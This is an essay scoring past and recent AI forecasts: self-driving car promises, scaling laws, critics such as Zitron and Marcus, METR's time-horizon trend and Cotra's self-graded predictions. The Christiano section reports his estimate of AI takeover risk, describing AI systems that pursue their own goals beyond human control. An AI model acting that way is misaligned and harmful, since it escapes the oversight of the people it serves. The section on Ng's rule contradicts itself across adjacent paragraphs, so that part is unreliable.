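### Promises of self-driving cars

People who promised self-driving cars usually gave a year, so their record is easy to check. Boys Who Cried AI, another collection of failed predictions, includes the promise by Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project. Keenable's list includes those by Elon Musk and John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride company Lyft. The carmakers' promises come from their own announcements.

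| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models ready for sale | 2020 | Refuted |
| Urmson, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence at 16 | About 2020 | Refuted |
| Ford, 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2021 | Refuted |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Refuted |
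| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership almost over in big American cities | 2025 | Refuted |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the United States | 2017 | Refuted |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in a big city | 2019 | Refuted |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Refuted |

These are not eight independent mistakes. Everyone had seen the same impressive demonstrations and assumed that a product would follow within about five years. Carmakers and Lyft were also competing for investors, and Tesla was already charging customers for a self-driving feature it had yet to deliver, so a confident date was worth money. Urmson was careful enough to say only that his team was "committed" to the goal. (Waymo, as the project is now called, did open accounts to teenagers in Phoenix, in July 2025.)

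Some promises missed by more than others. General Motors was about three years late, since its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. The million robotaxis Musk promised would have been about 250 times as many cars as Waymo, the largest American service, had in October 2026. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in many cities, so the engineers were right that the technology could work, but they underestimated how long it would take to handle the rare cases. Zimmer was wrong that passengers would give up their own cars.

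### Ng's one-second rule

In 2016 Andrew Ng, one of the most prominent enthusiasts for deep learning, wrote that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought, "either now or in the near future". Many people found this one-second rule bold, but he proposed it in an article about how limited AI still was, and he warned that these quick tasks are often parts of a larger process.

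Boys Who Cried AI marks Ng's rule wrong because in 2021 such automation was still narrow and unreliable. That seems harsh for a claim qualified by "probably" and given no date. One of Ng's examples was finding abusive posts online, and Mousa reports that machines now make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Another was judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, which Waymo's cars now do routinely. There are still exceptions, such as recognizing that a freeway lane is closed or that you need your car at the car wash, which most people do at once. On the whole, the rule has held so far.

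Andrew Ng's 2016 rule, that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, now looks far too narrow. Coding agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a working day. Anyone who used the rule in 2016 to decide which work was safe from AI would have put programming and mathematics near the top of the list. Thinking time was a reasonable measure for the networks Ng had in mind, which took one input and gave one quick answer, but it doesn't suit language models, which can spread a long task over thousands of passes.

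### Optimists with a graph

Some optimists argued from measurements instead of demonstrations. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights, and measured each one's loss. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. (For each token it is −ln p, where p is that probability, averaged over a large amount of text.) If neither data nor computation is in short supply, they found, the loss depends on the number of weights N roughly as follows:

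L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5%. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the law is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend.

For the 1.5-billion-weight model, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30. A model choosing among e^2.30, or about 10, equally likely tokens would have the same loss. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the formula gives 1.60, the same as choosing among about 5. Halving the number of options therefore takes about 117 times as many weights. The improvement is slow and expensive but predictable, so a company can decide in advance whether to pay for it.

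Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data and computation. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 that year, Brown and colleagues reported that the law for computation still held, with small deviations, for models using 100 times as much computation as before. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that the trend has to flatten eventually, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

Gwern Branwen began his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared. He argued that a model can at first lower its loss by learning spelling and grammar, but that the last improvements are the hardest and require something like reasoning. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", for example, it helps to be able to multiply. In the strong version of his hypothesis, researchers who have a design that scales well need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour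 will appear because it is the easiest way to predict the data. His main evidence was GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples. He thought most researchers, including those at the big laboratories, were not taking this evidence seriously.

| Prediction from 2020 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling predictably as models grow (Kaplan and colleagues) | Held so far | The law for computation held for GPT-3, and developers still plan training with such curves. |
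| A bigger budget should go mostly into a bigger model (Kaplan and colleagues) | Refuted | Smaller models with more data did better. |
| Larger models will gain abilities that nobody trained them for specifically (Branwen) | Held so far | Models learned to program, translate and explain jokes largely from predicting text. |
| Larger networks are all that human-level AI requires (the strong hypothesis) | Cannot be scored | It has no date, and developers changed the training as well as the size. |

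The mistake about how to divide computation between model size and training text shows that trends on a graph can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model more than five times as large but train it on less than twice as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the work with better-chosen training settings and found that both should grow about threefold. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, beat a DeepMind model four times its size that was trained with the same amount of computation.

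A falling loss also isn't enough to predict when a model will gain a particular ability. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights got only about half of its two-digit additions right, while the full model got them all right, but the loss curve was smooth and showed no sign of that jump. The curves also didn't predict how reliable the models would be or what employers would do with them. Branwen argued that falling loss would lead to reasoning, and the argument turned out to be a good one, but Kaplan's measurements alone did not establish that conclusion.

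### Why technologists misjudge professions

In 2022 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They blamed the overconfidence on a belief that any new problem can be solved with the same networks and training methods, given enough examples. People who believe this pay little attention to how problems differ. Predicting whether someone will commit a crime, for example, differs from recognising a face because the answer depends on things that have not happened yet.

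Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that researchers who believe this see doctors or social workers mainly as a source of labelled data, and so never learn what the work involves. They compared these researchers to an inventor of the typewriter who announces the end of writers. Most machine learning had gone into advertising and recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so its developers were used to calling a problem solved once a system did well on a benchmark.

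For decades, neural network researchers had been told what their networks could not do, and they had often proved the skeptics wrong. So when someone told them that AI could not predict crime or job performance, they assumed this skeptic was wrong too. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the earlier barriers had been technical, while many of the new ones involved institutions and people.

Radiology fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account almost perfectly, but self-driving cars fit only part of it. Urmson and his engineers could all drive, and they knew the problem better than nearly anyone who doubted them. Their predictions failed because of rare cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor also mention ("The last 10% is 90% of the effort"). The two researchers' claim about predicting people's lives also seems to have held so far, probably because any data collected beforehand is mostly missing the events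 that decide someone's future.

The essay was much less successful at predicting what AI would be able to do. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that general methods had beaten specialist knowledge at chess, Go, vision and language, but called these "highly circumscribed" domains or tasks and said that the lesson did not hold outside them. A reader objected at once that language is nothing like chess, and that it looks well defined only to people who don't study it. The reader was right, and this weakens the essay's argument, because it means general methods had already begun to succeed in a messy domain. Within months ChatGPT was drafting letters, explaining contracts and writing code, although no expert in any of these trades had designed it for the job. The essay also said technologists were wrong to assume that past trends would continue, but the trends in capability did continue.

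Neural networks have overcome so many supposed limits on language and reasoning that new claims of such limits deserve some suspicion. But that record provides very little evidence on questions of a different kind, such as whether an insurer will cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed.

### Capability, dates or adoption?

Optimists were wrong less often about capability than about other things. Networks can read many scans as well as specialists, cars can drive themselves, and larger language models became much more capable. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg said one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to beat people at vision, hearing, language and general cognition. *Boys Who Cried AI* counts this as a failure. "Partly refuted" is fairer, since the best models of 2026 beat most people at many tests of language and reasoning, though not at everything a person can see or work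 out.

Optimists' dates were usually too early for tasks that required a machine to act safely in the world, but not always for other tasks. Ng's rule implied less progress than there has been, and even Branwen's essay gave no timetable for proofs of famous conjectures.

The worst errors were about adoption. In 2012 the investor Vinod Khosla predicted that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within about a decade. By 2022 there were more doctors than in 2012, and software had taken over very little of their work. Khosla's prediction required the software to work, hospitals to buy it, regulators to approve it, insurers to cover it and patients to accept it. If each of these had an independent 70% chance of happening in time, the chance of all five would be about 17%.

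Even when AI can do a task, adding it to the existing process may waste much of its ability. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors can also come to rely on AI too much, and Sánchez cites studies in which their accuracy fell sharply when the software was wrong.

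Some predictions from these years could refer to either capability or adoption. In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, said that within 15 years AI would "be able to replace" about 40% of the world's jobs. His prediction runs to 2033, and it could turn out to be right even if most of those jobs still exist then.

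## Skeptical and optimistic claims made in 2025 and 2026

Most claims made since the start of 2025 are too recent to score, but we can work out what each one predicts and what would show it to be wrong. That is easier to do fairly before anyone knows the answers. The skeptics include LeCun, Brooks, Marcus and Ed Zitron, a publicist with a popular newsletter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the evaluators at METR have described very fast progress, as has Paul Christiano, who fears where it leads.

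### LeCun's "pure" language models

LeCun thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to build something else. He gives three reasons in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

- A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, because there are only so many words. It cannot do this for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants systems to ignore details they cannot predict, as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.
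- Planning requires what he calls a world model, which takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation. He says that "a pure LLM doesn't really have the prediction and planning abilities" this involves.
- Companies pay experts to write model answers to train on, but there is no end to the questions people might ask. When a question is too far from the training examples, "you get nonsense".

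His alternative is a network that first reduces its input to an abstract summary and then makes predictions about the summary. Such a network can fail by producing the same summary for every input, which makes prediction trivial.

Like Chollet's 2017 essay, this is an argument from principle. The point about video is plausible, given how slowly robots have improved, and the car wash question is a good example of the nonsense he describes. The point about planning is much weaker, because Gemini, without using any tools, solved more of the 360 new planning tasks than a prize-winning planning program did.

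LeCun can reply that Gemini is not a "pure" language model. He already says this of systems that generate many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best. By that definition he may never be wrong, because the models people use in 2026 have all had further training. His claim is more testable for tasks in the physical world, where he expects systems with world models to do better.

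### Brooks's list for 2036

Brooks has added five predictions that run to 1 January 2036, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. One is about quantum computers, and the other four are based mostly on his experience with machines that companies have tried to sell.

He predicts that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and adds, "No one else matters." This rules out Tesla. He will be wrong if a third company is providing a large share of American driverless rides in 2035.

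On robots, he writes that "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". "Pathetic" needs a definition, such as a list of household jobs and a time limit for each. In 2018 he expected dexterous hands to be generally available by 2040. If the newer prediction is right, engineers will have about four years after 2036 to meet that date.

He expects researchers to propose several new kinds of network that go well beyond today's, with no clear winner by 2036. This is somewhat inconsistent with his decision to count language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, because he now says the recent successes rest on a type of system that dates from 1960.

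Brooks's last prediction is that language models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be "key to non annoying/dangerous/stupid deployments", and that developers will surround models with other mechanisms to keep them in check. The second part already looks right, since coding agents run tests and mathematicians use Lean. The first part cannot be scored as worded. Programmers find coding agents useful even though the agents cannot trace their code back to particular training data, but Brooks could still call any such product annoying.

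### Luu's review of Ed Zitron

Zitron argues that AI has little use and that the companies selling it will collapse. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, published in September 2026, compares Zitron's predictions with what happened.

| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. |
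| Google's forecast of 500 million users for Gemini was so unrealistic that its chief executive deserved to be fired | Gemini had 750 million by the end of the year. |
| The coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion in 2026. |
| The AI bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | It had not popped by the end of June. |

Luu began with a Reddit post that listed Zitron's failed predictions, but worried that its author had picked the worst ones. So he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without asking for right or wrong ones, read the posts it linked to, and corrected ChatGPT's reading where he disagreed. He left out predictions that nobody could test and those almost bound to come true. For example, the Reddit post counted OpenAI's survival as a miss, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money,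 and it raised the money.

This method is reasonable, but it does not produce a reliable percentage. The sample was not random, Luu scored it alone, and he dropped some of Zitron's correct predictions because they were too safe. He also says that he started the review after four hours of sleep and that it almost certainly contains errors. After publication, he changed one entry because a reader pointed out that Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5. These flaws do not excuse Zitron's wrong predictions, which he made with extreme confidence. If "so unrealistic that someone should be fired" means a 1% probability, the Gemini prediction has a Brier score of 0.98.

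Luu found that after November 2025 Zitron mostly made predictions that have no date or have yet to come due. Heer (2026), in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, quotes one that could be scored with a little work, Zitron's claim that without "all of the insane financialization" language models are "probably a $30 billion-a-year industry". OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were already earning at about that rate in December 2025. Zitron would presumably subtract money that AI companies pay each other, so a fair test would count only what customers outside the industry spend.

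Some doubts about the industry's finances don't depend on Zitron. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a commenter who expects programmers to switch to cheaper open models, which would leave OpenAI and Anthropic unable to pay for the computing they have ordered. That could happen even if models keep improving. Luu makes the related point that the failure of particular companies would change who gets rich but would not undo what the models can do.

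### From ability to profit

Marcus has also written about the business side of AI. On 13 November 2026, he wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that "it does look now like we may finally be near the end". Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had lost 29% of its value in six months, Oracle 35% and the data-centre company CoreWeave 54%. "Those numbers sure look like a bubble popping to me," he wrote. He was a little more certain three days later in *Game over, man?* (2026).

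This rests on an economic argument that Marcus has made since August 2023. He argues that all the AI companies use similar methods and data, so none can stay ahead for long, and they have to compete on price while training gets more expensive. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. Much of his argument has held up. OpenAI no longer has the clear lead it had in 2023, prices have fallen, and profits are rare. Marcus admits that he was surprised by how long the high valuations lasted.

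The share prices are weaker evidence. Part of the fall followed the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had financed many smaller AI companies. According to HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026), Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Investors may still have paid far too much, but it is hard to judge from three weeks in which the leading company lost and regained its chief executive.

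Marcus's business prediction is separate from his 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. Even if every AI company went bankrupt next year, that would not make the 2022 claim true. He deserves credit for making the business prediction three years ago, before it was convenient, so he did not invent it to disguise a retreat from the earlier claim.

The two claims are even in tension. Price wars break out when several companies sell something customers want and none can stop the others from selling it. Airlines have lost money for long periods while selling a service that works. So low profits are very weak evidence about what models can do.

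The argument about reliability is closer to the older claim. Marcus argues that models make too many mistakes to earn back what companies spend on them, and that even if they improve, "they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions". This is a fair refinement, because he has complained about mistakes since 2018 and now explains why they matter. He also concedes that models may well get better. Zitron, by contrast, said in 2024 that models could not improve much further, then in January 2026 that they were "basically the same as they were a year ago". He should have admitted that his 2024 prediction was wrong before arguing about revenue.

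### Who writes the code?

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months. He based this on what he saw at his own company, where programmers had the newest models and strong reasons to use them.

The six months ended that September. In October he said that the prediction had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. But he had said "the code", without limiting it to a few companies, and the rest of the industry was far below 90%. Google, which has been quick to adopt AI, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of its new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. The first part of his forecast was therefore wrong, though it accurately described where leading AI companies were heading. The second part is hard to score because he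 said "may", but it came true later than he suggested, if at all.

AI can also write a large share of code without replacing any of a programmer's work. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand and then asks an agent for 900 more, mostly tests and small tools that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes as much by hand as before. Amodei said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. Newspapers often misreported his forecast as one about jobs.

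### Extending METR's line

METR's time horizon is the length of task (mostly in software, and in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours and found that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon in hours after t months will be

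H(t) = 27 × 2^(t/3.6)

which is about ten times as long each year. The trend used to be slower. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a doubling time of about 135 days for the first part of 2025 and 210 days over the longer run.

| Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |
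| 135 days | 180 hours | 1,100 hours | 7,500 hours |
| 210 days | 90 hours | 300 hours | 1,000 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so 28,000 hours is 14 years of work. At the slowest rate in the table, the horizon after three years is only six months of work. Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the horizon after a few years, and nobody knows which rate will apply. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that much higher spending on reinforcement learning might bring models to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

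Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects METR's time horizons much more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every horizon is too high by a factor of 2.3, models will reach any given task length only about four months later than the trend predicts. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR hired better people for the harder tasks, which would change the doubling time as well as the horizons.

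Some doublings of AI time horizons are easier than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with task length, so the recent growth is real, but a trend line that starts with very short tasks includes some easy doublings.

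A bigger worry is that METR's tasks leave out work that requires judgement. Its trend line is based on tasks that a program can check, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A model could reach a time horizon of 270 hours on software tasks and still be bad at deciding what software to write.

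The trend could also speed up. METR's other November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI now helps with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

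Checking next year's forecast will be expensive. At $100 an hour, timing one person on one 270-hour task costs $27,000, and timing three people on each of 20 such tasks costs $1.6 million. The result may also be less informative. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that a project that takes months usually consists of shorter jobs, whereas debugging a single error can't be divided among several people. If agents can reliably finish 80-hour tasks and keep good notes, a team of them might make progress on software projects of almost any length. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

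### Christiano's warning

Unlike most people who expect AI to improve quickly, Christiano does not expect to like the results. He helped invent the training method that turned language models into chatbots, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He began three lectures in Toronto that November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and that a person who tried to stop them would have no more success than someone trying to stop the American military.

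A week later, speaking for himself and not for the board, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and considerably higher if developers go ahead at full speed, in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) adds that his three-year estimate is close to 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps. These numbers are consistent, since 50% over three years is equivalent to about 21% a year.

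Christiano's reasoning rests partly on the trend in AI progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and by METR's study of Anthropic. He also argues that companies do not yet know how to control systems much more capable than people, and might have trouble stopping once they had built one. The trend is much easier to check than the argument about control. Christiano's forecasts of the trend have been too cautious, as when he gave AI an 8% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by the end of 2025.

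A year without a takeover would be almost no evidence of whether 10% was right. His Brier score would be 0.01, and someone who had said 1% would score 0.0001, but both would have expected no takeover. If companies slowed down, as he wants, his higher estimates would not apply. The forecast of superintelligence is more useful. Its deadline is November 2027, and he thinks it will probably not come true even if nobody slows down.

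### Terms that both sides could accept

Each of these claims could be turned into a forecast that an opponent might bet on. The table gives one possible forecast for each claim and the observation that would settle it.

| Who | Kind of reasoning | A version that can be scored | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Principle | Through 2030, robots with world models do household work better than robots run by models trained mainly to predict tokens. | A yearly contest in homes that no developer has seen |
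| Brooks | Experience with robots | At the start of 2036, no robot hand on sale can do ten ordinary household jobs at half a person's speed. | A timed test of the hands on sale |
| Zitron | Company finances | Customers outside the AI industry spend less than $30 billion on language models in 2028. | Audited revenue, without sales between AI companies |
| Marcus | Economics | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a profit in any full year up to 2028. | Their annual accounts |
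| Amodei | Experience at one company | In September 2025, AI wrote 90% of new code across the software industry. | Records from a random sample of companies |
| METR | Trend | The best public model has a time horizon of 135 to 540 hours in November 2027. | New tasks of that length, with people timed on them |
| Christiano | Trend, plus an argument about control | If developers do not slow down, AI is much better than people at almost everything by November 2027. | Blind comparisons with leading experts in many fields |

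Marcus's row omits share prices because they can fall for reasons unrelated to his argument. METR's range allows for an error of a factor of two in either direction.

### A forecaster who grades herself

Cotra writes forecasts with probabilities and dates, then publishes her mistakes. In December 2024 she predicted where AI would be a year later. She was too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the record jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she made her forecast. She was far too pessimistic about money. She expected the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion, and it reached $30.5 billion. (The starting figure she was given may have been too low, which would explain part of the error.)

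Cotra overestimated progress on benchmarks and underestimated revenue, though people usually expect benchmarks to exceed forecasts and usefulness to lag. Her errors are evidence against the view that skeptics are less likely to be wrong when they doubt AI's revenue than when they doubt its abilities.

For 2026, she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five with about a 20% chance. In August she checked on them with help from two AI models.

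| Area | 80% likely | In August | 20% likely | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a longer film good enough for a festival | Not yet |
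| Making games | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If her probabilities are well calibrated, about four tasks in the 80% column and one in the 20% column will succeed, for an average Brier score of 0.16. So far that looks about right. The one success she considered unlikely is in mathematics. She doubted only whether a model could explain its results well enough to write the paper, and OpenAI's six papers on exotic spheres have since weakened that doubt. She also gave a 10% chance to AI taking over nearly all research at the leading AI company during 2026, and a 0.5% chance to people permanently losing control of AI.

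She forecast that METR's time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. In March, after a new Claude model reached about 12 hours, she decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had become harder in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but her original forecast now looks better than the revised one.
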